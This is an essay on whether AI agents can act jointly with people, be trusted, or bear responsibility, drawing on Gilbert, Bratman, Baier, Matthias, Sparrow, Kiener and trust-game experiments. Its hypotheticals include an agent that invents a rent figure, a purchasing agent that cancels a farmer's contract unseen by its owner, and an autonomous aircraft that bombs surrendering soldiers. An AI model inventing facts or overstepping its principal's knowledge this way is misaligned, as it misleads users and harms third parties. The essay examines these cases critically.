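Gilbert starts from what people doing something together owe each other. Suppose Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack walks so fast that Sue can't keep up. She is entitled to rebuke him, which she wouldn't be if they merely happened to be going the same way. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to walk at a pace she can manage, and that Sue owes him the same.

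In her view, these obligations come from a "joint commitment", which arises when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other. I can drop a private plan to go for a walk whenever I like, but Jack can't cancel his walk with Sue unless she releases him.

Many philosophers find this too strict, since people seem able to leave a joint activity without permission. The account may also be circular, because exchanging expressions of readiness already looks like something people do together. Bratman objects that some joint activities create no such obligations. For example, when two men are raiding a village, one can't rightly complain that the other is too lazy to look for loot. Gilbert replies that the lazy one does owe his partner some effort, though the obligation isn't a moral one.

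Bratman thinks that obligations usually accompany joint action without being part of what makes it joint. He explains them by T. M. Scanlon's moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created in others. In Bratman's *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Marta and José insincerely agree to walk to the bank, each intending to stop on the way. Gilbert holds that they still have a collective goal. Bratman denies that they share an intention, because what they actually intend explains why the walk will break down. He may still allow that each can criticise the other.

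### Writing a report with an AI agent

Suppose Nadia works for a tenants' charity and is writing a report on local rents with an AI agent. She writes the argument, while the agent collects figures and drafts the background chapter. They work in one document for a week, and the agent keeps notes from day to day.

| Condition | Nadia and the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they write the report (Bratman) | Nadia does. The agent pursues the goal, but philosophers dispute whether it intends anything. | Arguably met |
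| Their plans mesh, and not by luck (Bratman) | The agent revises its chapter when she changes the outline. | Arguably met |
| Each believes that the plan will work and depends on both (Bratman) | Nadia does. The agent's drafts leave room for her sections. | Arguably met |
| Each would give up the joint project if the other did (Bratman) | Nadia would. The agent might simply finish the report alone. | Unmet |
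| All this is common knowledge (Bratman) | Nadia can't know that the agent has intentions while that remains in dispute. | Unmet |
| Each responds to the other as they work (Bratman) | Both edit in the light of the other's changes. | Met |
| Each openly expresses readiness (Gilbert) | Nadia proposes the work and the agent generates an acceptance. | Arguably met |
| Neither can withdraw alone (Gilbert) | Nadia can close the program without asking. | Unmet |
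| Each owes the other a contribution (Gilbert) | The agent has no complaint if she loses interest. | Unmet |

We can test whether their plans mesh by changing one plan. If Nadia cuts her section on student housing and the agent then drops its student figures without being told to, their work does not fit together merely by chance.

The two failures on Bratman's account may not matter much. Ludwig argues that the conditions about belief, interdependence and common knowledge aren't needed. Members of a group might attempt something important while doubting that they will succeed or that the others will keep going. If their intentions to do it together are satisfied, it is hard to deny that they did it together intentionally. Ludwig compares adding Bratman's conditions to requiring that everyone wear orange hats, though he grants that Bratman's conditions make a shared intention more stable.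 If he is right, the case depends mainly on whether the agent intends that they write the report.

List would probably say that an artificial agent can have intentions, since it represents a goal and acts on it. Keshet would deny this, because he thinks LLMs lack intrinsic intentionality. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby argue that collaborators must both intend the end, so a cook who helps with a hollandaise sauce at gunpoint isn't really collaborating. They argue that machines can be experts in choosing means but cannot choose or reconsider ends, which come from a designer or a user.

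Where the end comes from can't be decisive, though, since Nadia still intends to write the report even if her director assigned it. Strasser and Wilby's point about reconsidering is better, because Nadia could decide the report isn't worth writing. Some artificial agents now decline tasks or suggest a different aim, so they are slightly more capable of this than Strasser and Wilby supposed. But it isn't clear that an agent trained to refuse certain requests is weighing ends for itself.

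A puzzle from David Velleman suggests another difference. I can intend only what I think is up to me, but whether we write a report together is partly up to you. Bratman answers that I can still intend it if I can reasonably predict that you will do your part. Nadia hardly has this problem, because she can settle the matter by typing an instruction. The agent therefore looks less like a partner, since the puzzle arises only when both parties have a real say.

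Gilbert's conditions are more clearly unmet. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, say that people and machines can share goals but not joint commitments. They would class Nadia's arrangement as "cooperation", in which the human defines the common goal but doesn't fully anticipate what the machine will do. They also note that robotics researchers nearly always adopt an account like Bratman's, which they can model as information processing. One proposal in tort law also builds on Bratman's conditions.

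Schmidt and Loidolt think that a machine without experience could only mimic commitment, because it would lack the inner affirmation behind a human promise. This is a weak objection to Gilbert's version, since Gilbert thinks Marta and José's agreement binds them even though they affirm nothing inwardly. The more serious difficulty is that nobody treats the agent as a party that can release Nadia or demand her help. This is close to Fenoglio's view that a commitment requires a standing in a practice.

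### Infants, animals and minimal joint action

Critics reply that these accounts require too much of everybody. A one-year-old can tidy up toys with her father, but she probably doesn't know that he knows that she intends her plan to mesh with his. Strasser and Wilby trace these requirements partly to Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can have a belief or intention in isolation. On his view, to intend to pour coffee, you must believe that coffee is a liquid, that you can pour liquids, and much else. They object that his view does not allow for children becoming agents gradually.

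The reply works better against Davidson than against Bratman. Bratman means his conditions only to be sufficient, so he can allow that infants act jointly in some simpler way. But the critics are right that a machine's failure to meet his conditions doesn't show that it can't act jointly.

In *From tools to social agents*, Anna Strasser argued that partners in a joint action need not have the same abilities, as when an adult plays with a child. *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (Strasser 2024) divides minimal joint action into minimal agency and minimal coordination. Minimal agency doesn't require consciousness or a rich network of beliefs. Minimal coordination requires an exchange of social information and some ability to anticipate what the partner will do next, which can be automatic and unreflective. It also involves a "minimal sense of commitment". Ordinary commitment combines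 an expectation about the other person with a motivation to do one's own part, but Strasser accepts either alone, and in the most minimal case only the human has a sense of commitment.

Nadia and her agent would easily qualify. But if only Nadia has a sense of commitment, she is rather like the person who thinks someone else is helping to push the car. Her expectation may explain why she works well with the agent, but it doesn't commit the agent to anything. Schmidt and Loidolt similarly insist that a person's feeling of having a partner doesn't make the machine a partner.

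Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, explore the idea that chatting with an LLM is neither tool use nor properly social, and that future models might be junior participants in joint actions. Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept children and animals as junior participants, but not machines. They argue that emotions help children and animals connect with others even when their reasoning is limited. On their view, an artificial system can act with a purpose but can't enter a social relationship.

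The comparison with animals is uncertain. Some research suggests that bonobos and dogs have some of what joint intention requires. But in *Indiscriminate sociality*, puppies whose play with a person was interrupted didn't prefer to start again with that person. They may have just wanted to play, without any particular tie to their partner.

Even if Strasser is right about joint action, taking part in one doesn't automatically make a machine responsible for the outcome. She and Wilby suggest that we could assign machines some moral responsibility within a limited domain, and that a person who can't predict or react quickly enough may deserve a smaller share. But they also mention that when a parent and child act together, the one who causes a fatal mistake may not be morally responsible for it. If a toddler helping a parent bake a cake tips in the salt, the two were still baking together,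 but the parent should have been watching. Similarly, Nadia can deserve less blame for a bad report without the agent deserving more.

### Goodwill, interests and commitments

Suppose the agent invents a figure for the average rent. Nadia doesn't notice, and the town council dismisses her report. She relied on the agent, meaning she acted expecting it to perform. Whether it could have betrayed her depends on whether she trusted it and on what trust is.

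In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Baier thought that when we trust someone, we rely on that person's goodwill toward us, which leaves us open to betrayal if they turn out to be hostile or indifferent. Kant's neighbours relied only on his habits, which were so regular that they could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

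On Baier's account, if the agent has no goodwill, Nadia can only rely on it, and it can't betray her, however friendly its tone. Whether the account excludes every unfeeling machine depends on whether caring requires feeling, as Véliz holds and Semler denies. Richard Holton pointed out that trust must involve more than relying on goodwill, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

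Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), explained trust through incentives. I trust you if I think your interests "encapsulate" mine, meaning that you have your own reason to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. It isn't enough for our interests to coincide, since two passengers on a sinking boat can both want it to stay afloat without caring what happens to each other.

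An AI agent could act much as if it valued its relationship with Nadia, especially if its developer rewarded it in training when users came back. But if she cancels her subscription, the company loses something and the agent doesn't, so the company's interests may encapsulate hers. On Hardin's account, she can trust the company but only rely on the agent, unless agents come to have interests of their own. Betrayal matters less in this account than in Baier's. If the company finds that keeping Nadia happy is no longer profitable, she has misjudged its incentives, but saying that it wronged her requires a further moral claim.

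In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. This explains why I neither trust nor distrust a stranger to buy me lunch. Hawley includes commitments that are unspoken or come with a role.

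On this definition Nadia may really trust the agent, because she only needs to *believe* it has a commitment to give her accurate figures. But if it has no such commitment, her trust is misplaced and it hasn't betrayed her. People can therefore trust a machine that can't betray them. A nurse's role gives her commitments, and we can ask her to answer for neglecting them. It is doubtful that we can do this with the agent, so its role as a research assistant may not give it a commitment. The company, however, can make commitments, for instance by advertising that its agent checks every figure against a source.

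### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as no longer checking up on each other. They object to measuring trust by how much people cooperate, as researchers do with the trust game, because this confuses trust with one of its effects. They also want a measure that doesn't require knowing what is in an agent's mind.

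In their model, two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting, and checking the other's move has a cost. A player who always copies the partner's last move bears this cost every round. A "trust-based" player also starts by copying, but keeps a tally of the partner's moves. Once she has seen the partner cooperate often enough, she usually cooperates without checking and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, she goes back to copying for the rest of the game.

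Suppose she checks every round until her partner has cooperated three times, and then checks each later round with a probability of one in four. In a game of 13 rounds with an honest partner, she will check about 5.5 times on average instead of 13. But a partner who cooperates three times and then always defects will exploit her in an average of (1 − 0.75¹⁰) / 0.25, or about 3.8, of the ten later rounds before she catches him.

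Perret and colleagues let strategies like these compete, with players tending to adopt the strategy of whoever did better. Trust helped cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large. It also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake, because a trusting player may miss the mistake and keep cooperating, whereas a player who always checks and copies its partner's move will retaliate.

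By this definition, Nadia trusts her agent if she checks its first twenty figures, finds them correct, and then checks only one in four, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it. AI agents can also trust each other. But the definition covers both trust and what Baier would call reliance. The partner who behaves well for three rounds and then cheats looks like a traitor, and an AI agent could do the same. A thermometer that is accurate for a month and then drifts produces a similar pattern, though nobody thinks it has betrayed its owner.

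Reduced checking is also an imperfect sign of trust. Nadia may stop checking because her deadline is an hour away, or keep checking a trusted colleague's figures because the charity's rules require it. The measure is still useful in experiments on trust in machines, where researchers can observe people's behavior more easily than their beliefs about what they are owed, but it can't establish whether anyone has wronged Nadia.

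### Can AI only be relied on?

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that people establish a relationship of trust with AI and that developers make AI trustworthy. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) argues that this is a mistake. Affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, require the trusted party to have certain emotions or motives, and normative accounts require that we can hold it responsible for what it does. Ryan argues that AI systems meet neither requirement. They do satisfy the rational account, which treats trust as roughly a well-founded expectation that the other party will perform, but Ryan thinks this is reliance rather than trust. He adds that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI.

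The first part of the argument depends on the dispute about whether machines can be responsible. If Semler is right that a future machine could be a moral agent without consciousness, such a machine might meet the normative requirement. The worry about diverting responsibility resembles Véliz's warning about blaming algorithms, and it doesn't settle the dispute either. But for current artificial agents, Ryan's conclusion follows from most accounts on which trust can be betrayed.

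Some philosophers reply that his idea of trust is too narrow. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do what we need. A climber trusts her rope in this sense, and may feel something like betrayal if it snaps. In *Keep trusting!* (2023), Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues argue that trust in AI and trust between people have a common core but differ, so AI can be trustworthy without goodwill. They think that calling AI merely reliable leaves out the ethics of how people design and use it.

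Nguyen is surely right that we depend on some objects more deeply than "reliance" suggests. Nadia may have built her whole working week around the agent, and its failure may shake her more than a broken printer would. But a climber whose rope fails doesn't think the rope owes her an apology. If she complains, it will be to the manufacturer or the friend who said the rope was safe. Ryan could accept his critics' use of the word "trust" and keep his main point, that the machine isn't the one who has let Nadia down.

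### Trust in the people behind the system

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that we become persons through our relationships with others. When Nadia uses the agent, she enters an indirect relationship with the people who designed it, deployed it and made the rules for it. If they designed it to encourage over-reliance or emotional attachment, and this leads to deception, they have violated norms of honesty and respect. Amugongo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that trustworthiness is a property a company can certify in its system.

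They also think that people can have good reasons for distrust. Someone who has experienced surveillance or discrimination may rightly distrust even a system that complies with every rule. They recommend a long collaboration between developers and the communities that will use a system. For a tool that advises doctors on antibiotics, for example, patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help decide what it is for, which data it uses and what counts as success.

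This account explains how the agent's failure could be a betrayal by somebody, but it fits some uses of AI better than others. Ubuntu grounds trust in personal knowledge, reputation and shared experience. A clinic may get to know the team that built its antibiotic tool, but Nadia has never met anyone who worked on her agent and probably never will. Amugongo and colleagues also sometimes describe the AI system itself as a party that people trust. Reserving that role for the people and organisations behind the system would be more consistent with their argument.

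If people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, only a person or organisation can wrong the user when an expectation is broken. So we have to ask who led Nadia to expect accurate figures. If the company advertised that its agent checked every figure, and knew it didn't, the company wronged her by breaking a commitment. If a colleague connected the agent to a database he knew was full of errors and told her it was fine, he wronged her. If the company warned her plainly that the agent sometimes invents figures, and she sent off the report without checking, she has no complaint against the company, though the council may have one against her.

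It is also possible that the company tested the agent properly and was honest about its limits, and that Nadia checked as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask, but the one figure she didn't check was false. In that case, nobody has wronged her, even though her report has failed and she may be furious with the agent.

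## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible if the machine is not

Omar, who runs a café, tells his AI purchasing agent to keep the kitchen stocked as cheaply as possible. The agent agrees to buy 40 kilos of strawberries a week from Ruth, a farmer, for ten weeks at $6 a kilo, so she turns away another buyer. After two weeks the agent finds strawberries elsewhere for $5 a kilo and cancels. This saves $320 for Omar, who never saw the deal. Ruth has to sell the remaining 320 kilos to a jam maker for $2 a kilo, so she loses $1,280.

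If a human buyer had done this on his own initiative, Ruth would blame him. But many philosophers think current artificial systems can't deserve blame. If that is true of this agent, either someone else is to blame for her loss or nobody is.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the second possibility, that nobody is responsible. He starts with how we usually divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes neither is responsible. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame her, and society would bear the cost.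 Matthias thinks that machines that learn will make it much more common for nobody to be responsible.

1. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on while people are using it.
2. As a result, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
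4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.
5. The machine isn't responsible either.
6. So no one is responsible.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. An engineer could not have found the problem by reading the program either. Older AI systems stored information as explicit rules, which people could inspect and correct, but a neural network stores it across its connections, so engineers can only test the network and watch what it does.

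Most of today's AI agents don't fit the first step well, since their weights don't change during use. This doesn't matter much, because the rest of the argument requires only that the agent's behavior surprise everyone. Omar's agent could do that because of its original training, even if it never learned anything afterwards.

What people have to predict matters more. The elevator company couldn't predict that this executive would wait half an hour on that day. But Matthias also says that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so the company could predict that somebody would eventually wait too long. He admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Similarly, nobody at the company that runs Omar's agent could have predicted that it would cancel Ruth's strawberries. But it would be strange if nobody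 there had ever thought that an agent told to buy cheaply might back out of a deal.

### War crimes and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners is expensive or that the attack will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers charging the programmers, the officer who ordered the aircraft's use, and the aircraft itself, and finds none of these options satisfactory.

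He relies less than Matthias on the machine's unpredictability. He thinks that if an agent's action comes from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for it, so the more autonomous a weapon is, the less we can blame the people who built or deployed it. But he also doubts that we could hold the weapon responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, describes his view as being that the machine is competent enough to excuse the people but not to bear responsibility itself.

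Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He argues that a just war requires someone we can hold responsible for the deaths. This is the least respect we owe an enemy, and relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help for a while, but he expects the increasing speed of battle to push armies into letting machines decide.

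A different example casts doubt on the claim about autonomy. Suppose an officer gives a child soldier a gun, and the child kills civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, point out that we may not blame the child, but we would blame the officer. Like Sparrow's aircraft, the child is somewhat autonomous and not fully responsible, yet this does not excuse the officer. Sparrow could reply that everyone knows children have poor judgment, whereas the aircraft may have behaved perfectly in every test. This is fair, but it makes an officer's excuse depend on what he could foresee, as in Matthias's argument, rather than on the machine's autonomy.

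Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They suggest that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". Victims' relatives would then know whom to ask, and the army would know whom to discipline. This provides accountability, but it is less clear that the person would be to blame, since someone who offers to serve a thief's prison sentence does not become guilty of the theft.

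In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap". After a serious harm, people want to punish someone and expect the law to do it, but if a machine caused the harm and no person is at fault, there is no fitting target for punishment. Gogoshin reports Danaher's worry that the public would then lose trust in the rule of law. People might also punish someone who doesn't deserve it, such as the operator who happened to be nearest.

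The size of this gap depends partly on psychology, and experiments can test whether people who delegate a decision to a machine escape punishment for it. Some philosophers also doubt that we should satisfy the wish for retribution. Kraaijeveld argues that we shouldn't trust the intuitions behind it. Königs argues that sanctions meant to prevent future harm could give the public enough of a sense of justice. Ruth, for example, might be content if the company had to pay her and change its agent, even if nobody suffered for what happened.

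### Taking a risk

Lauwaert and Oimann reject part of Matthias's third step, the claim that responsibility requires control over what happens after you act. They imagine a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car at that moment, but he knew the risk, could weigh it, and chose to drive, so they think he is responsible. They say the same about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car. Neither knows when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident are possible. If nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a gap.

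Someone who believes in the control condition might object that the driver did control whether he got into the car. We could then trace his responsibility back to that decision, just as we traced John's to ignoring the sign above the treadmill button. This would preserve the control condition, but it would also close most of the responsibility gap, since most people who use an AI system decided to use it.

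One weakness of the example is that driving with a serious risk of seizures is reckless. Every careful driver knows she might hit a cyclist one day, and we don't usually blame her if it happens through no fault of hers. The owner of a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver seems more like her than like the man with epilepsy. Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that by "responsible" they only mean that someone is a candidate for punishment, and that we needn't punish every candidate. But it is hard to see why the careful driver should even be a candidate.

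So whether Omar is to blame depends on whether it was reasonable to let the agent make deals he would never see. If he had read that such agents often cancel orders, it probably wasn't. If the company had told him that the agent always honours its agreements, and the agent had done so for a year, he looks as innocent as the careful driver. Ruth should then ask what grounds the company had for telling him that.

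Lauwaert and Oimann add that a real responsibility gap might not be so bad. One reason we hold people responsible is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but a programmer can sometimes fix a machine without our punishing anyone. Another reason is to show that the victim mattered, and they suggest that a funeral can do that too. This suggestion seems weak. A funeral shows that a dead soldier mattered, but his family doesn't learn from it why he died, and Sparrow is right that they would want to know.

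### Many people who owe an answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an AI system causes harm, but argues that someone is still responsible. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand an answer from him, even if all he can say is that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

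Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", "strict" because it doesn't require fault. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver can't undo the accident, but he can do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents. David Shoemaker argues that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment.

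With AI systems, many people can meet Kiener's conditions at once. In one of his cases, Carol has designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors detect a brief clearing, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Adding testers, regulators and interface designers to the case would not excuse either of them. He therefore thinks that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

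On this view Ruth can demand answers from Omar, from the company, and from the people who developed the model. Omar wrote the instruction, and anyone who buys from small suppliers ought to guard against letting them down. He might say that it never occurred to him that the agent would break its word. Someone at the company might say that they had tested whether the agent overspent but not whether it kept its agreements. That answer would give Ruth a good reason to blame the company, which she didn't have before she asked. Kiener is happy with that result, because he only objects to looking for someone to blame before hearing the answers.

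Kiener thinks abundance creates a dilemma, because there are too many people to hold them all answerable, but it would be unfair to pick out just a few. It helps if some of them take responsibility voluntarily, since we then have their permission to hold them answerable. The dilemma may also be less serious than he suggests. Public inquiries often question dozens of witnesses, and Kiener says it may be appropriate to approach those with a higher degree of responsibility first. It would not be unfair for Ruth to start with Omar, since the agent was acting on his behalf.

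If a responsibility gap means that there is nobody to blame, Kiener hasn't shown that there are no gaps. He replies that a gap also requires something to be missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap. He doesn't see what we would still need blame for if we had a fair way of making people answer for what AI systems do. This is fairly convincing for the lorry driver but less so for the soldiers who were trying to surrender, because their families may want more than an explanation from every engineer who worked on the aircraft.

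### Many hands

In 1980 Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that List uses to argue that companies can be responsible. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person hadn't checked them, and the designers hadn't put lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, we could know everything about what happened and still find nobody to blame.

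In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency we think AI systems have. Either it is the problem of many hands, or we have to stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that a collective can be responsible.

The many-hands view fits some versions of Ruth's case well. Suppose the developer rewarded the model in training for saving money and hardly tested whether it kept promises. The company then removed the screen for confirming cancellations because customers found it annoying, and Omar turned off his notifications. Ruth lost her money only because all of this happened together. The developer, the company and Omar share the blame, though it would be hard to say in what proportions.

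But if everyone took reasonable care, there is no blame to divide, however many people were involved. The many-hands view can cover this version only if it includes harms to which everyone contributed innocently. Extending it that way may be sensible, and would support Llorca Albareda's claim that the problem isn't special to AI, but Ruth would still have no one to blame.

Perhaps each employee did her own job well, but nobody was assigned to check the deals the agent cancelled. We might then blame the company as a whole for organising its work badly, if List is right that a group can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to its members'.

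Giving someone that job would give her role responsibility, like the gym manager's. Lauwaert and Oimann stress that the responsibility gap does not concern duties of this kind. Developers have to think about what their systems might do, and more carefully when the systems are unpredictable. Lauwaert and Oimann also hold that role responsibility always brings moral responsibility, since someone who neglects her duties can be blamed.

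According to Gogoshin, Bruce Waller thinks that a person can be in charge of a project without deserving praise or blame for how it goes, because her ability to run it well depends on luck. If he is right, the company can still put someone in charge of cancelled deals and expect her to deal with any problems. An AI agent can also have a role without being morally responsible, as Omar's agent does when it acts as his buyer. The agent's lack of moral responsibility makes it more important that a person has the job of supervising it.

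### What blame is for

Oimann and Tollon trace much of this debate to an older disagreement. Some philosophers think whether you are responsible depends on facts about you, such as how much control you had, and that other people's reactions are correct only if they match those facts. Strawson thought our practice of holding each other responsible comes first, and that being responsible means being a fitting target of that practice. Oimann and Tollon found no author who both believed in the responsibility gap and accepted Strawson's view.

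If responsibility always requires control, new technology can leave us with nobody who meets that requirement, whereas our practice of holding people responsible can adapt to new technology. The practice must have limits, because toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. So a follower of Strawson who blames the company for Ruth's loss still has to explain why the blame is fitting.

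Gogoshin accepts that there are responsibility gaps and asks what we lose because of them. Gogoshin finds two main purposes in the many accounts of what praise and blame do. One is to get people to behave responsibly, which reduces harm and helps them cooperate. The other is to repair harm already done, for instance through apologies and compensation. Blame may not serve either purpose very well. People may learn to avoid blame without learning to care about the reasons behind it, and a wrongdoer with no money or support may be unable to repair anything.

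Gogoshin takes two examples of a better approach from Waller. Toyota at first fired workers who made mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid their mistakes, and many cars had several defects. Later the company thanked workers for reporting problems and looked for the underlying causes, and it became famous for its quality. Air traffic control also made far fewer errors after it stopped treating them as individual negligence. Gogoshin suggests a similar approach to AI. The people with a stake in a system should decide together whether to deploy it, knowing how often it fails and how badly we need it. They could then treat its errors as chances to improve it.

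This is a better plan for preventing harm than for repairing it. The company could stop the agent from canceling orders without the customer's approval, which might protect other farmers more than blaming anyone would. But Ruth would still have lost $1,280. Insurance could cover her loss without anyone accepting blame, but someone would have to set it up and pay for it.

Toyota's workers and managers all had reason to want good cars, but in the strawberry deal, neither Omar nor the company has much reason to report the problem. Omar saves money when his agent breaks a deal, and the company attracts customers by saving them money. Even if blame does little good inside a well-run factory, Ruth may need some way to put pressure on people who profit from her loss.

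### Ethics sinks

Suppose Ruth complains, and the company replies that its agent made a serious error of judgment and has been suspended. Nobody has explained anything or paid her anything, but she may stop asking because the company seems to have found the culprit and punished it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this kind of arrangement an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something else, such as a machine, for a moral agent.

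Schmitz and Bryson describe two ways we may mistakenly hold a machine responsible. We may think we are punishing a system when we are only modifying it or switching it off. Floridi and Sanders suggested such measures as a way of censuring artificial agents, but Schmitz and Bryson think this is no more a punishment than swatting a fly. We may also think a system is a moral agent because it seems human, and a company can design it to seem that way.

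Schmitz and Bryson focus mainly on government offices, which work partly because officials care about their income, rank and freedom, and can't simply stop caring. A developer could make an AI system avoid penalties, but someone else could quickly remove that tendency, so a system that responds well to penalties today may not respond tomorrow. Unlike Véliz's argument, this one doesn't depend on whether the machine can feel. But it assumes that the purpose of responsibility is to maintain or improve society, and someone who thinks blame depends on what people deserve could reject that.

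In their view, ethics sinks result from bad design, and organisations can avoid them. There must be clear lines of human accountability, and the people who use an AI system must be able to check that it is working properly. Officials don't need to understand how the system works internally to check it. For example, if the system marks where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. An office should also not use AI where this would damage its legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

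Schmitz and Bryson think that this sort of checking is always possible if people can read what the office produces, which seems too optimistic. A letter that refuses someone a benefit may be easy to read, but to check whether the refusal is correct, an official might have to review the whole case again, and the office bought the system to save her that work. If she signs two hundred such letters a day, she is formally accountable for them but has little more control over the decisions than Omar had over the deal with Ruth.

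## Cooperation and trust games between people and machines

When someone treats us badly, we usually care whether they meant to. Economists can measure this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything, so she has to give up money to punish a low offer. In 1995 Sally Blount found that people would accept lower offers from a random device than from a person who stood to gain. In 2008 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher described a game in which the first player could give money to the second or take some away, and the second could then reward or punish the first. Second players reacted much less strongly when dice had chosen the first player's move.

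People who cared only about how much each player ended up with would have reacted the same way to the dice and to a person. Economists call the extra reaction to a person intention-based reciprocity, and researchers can use it as a rough test of whether people think a machine has intentions. Someone who repays a machine's generous move as she would a person's may be crediting it with good intentions, but she probably isn't if she reacts as she would to a roll of the dice.

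A machine has no obvious use for money, which makes trust games with machines harder to interpret. Someone who keeps the money a machine has entrusted to her may think that its trust deserves no thanks, or she may just think that money given to a machine is wasted. Experiments have only partly separated these explanations.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with people recruited on Amazon's online labour market. In their trust game, the first player could take a safe 30 points for each player or trust the second player, who then chose between giving them both 70 and keeping 100 for herself. Each point was worth 2 cents. The 403 participants each played once, with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers described the agent as a system in development that would reason much as people do,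 and they based its choices on those people had made in the same role.

As first players, people trusted the AI agent (78%) about as often as they trusted a human (74%). As second players, 75% reciprocated a human's trust but only 34% reciprocated the agent's. Most second players had expected their partner to trust them (83% with the agent, 79% with a human), so the lower rate wasn't a defense against an agent they expected to cheat.

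The gap was smaller in a prisoner's dilemma with 201 people, where 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI agent. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI agent.

Karpus and colleagues used a game called the stag hunt to test whether people just like to beat machines. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects gets 50 whatever happens, and leaves a cooperating partner with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the machine would defect, even though it meant giving up 50 points. Of the 205 participants, 80% cooperated with the AI agent and 86% with a human, a difference that may well be due to chance. People took advantage of the machine only when they gained points by doing so.

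The trust game isn't an ideal test of gratitude, because a first player who trusts you may only be hoping for 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which one move could only be kind. Player one decides whether to stop or go on. If she goes on, player two can stop, or he can go on and let her either split $2 equally or keep it all. He can't gain anything by going on, even if she splits the money. Among people whose partner had made this kind move, 43% of the 49 with a human partner shared the money, compared with only 22% of the 51 with an AI partner. Those who kept everything also felt less guilty if their partner was an AI agent.

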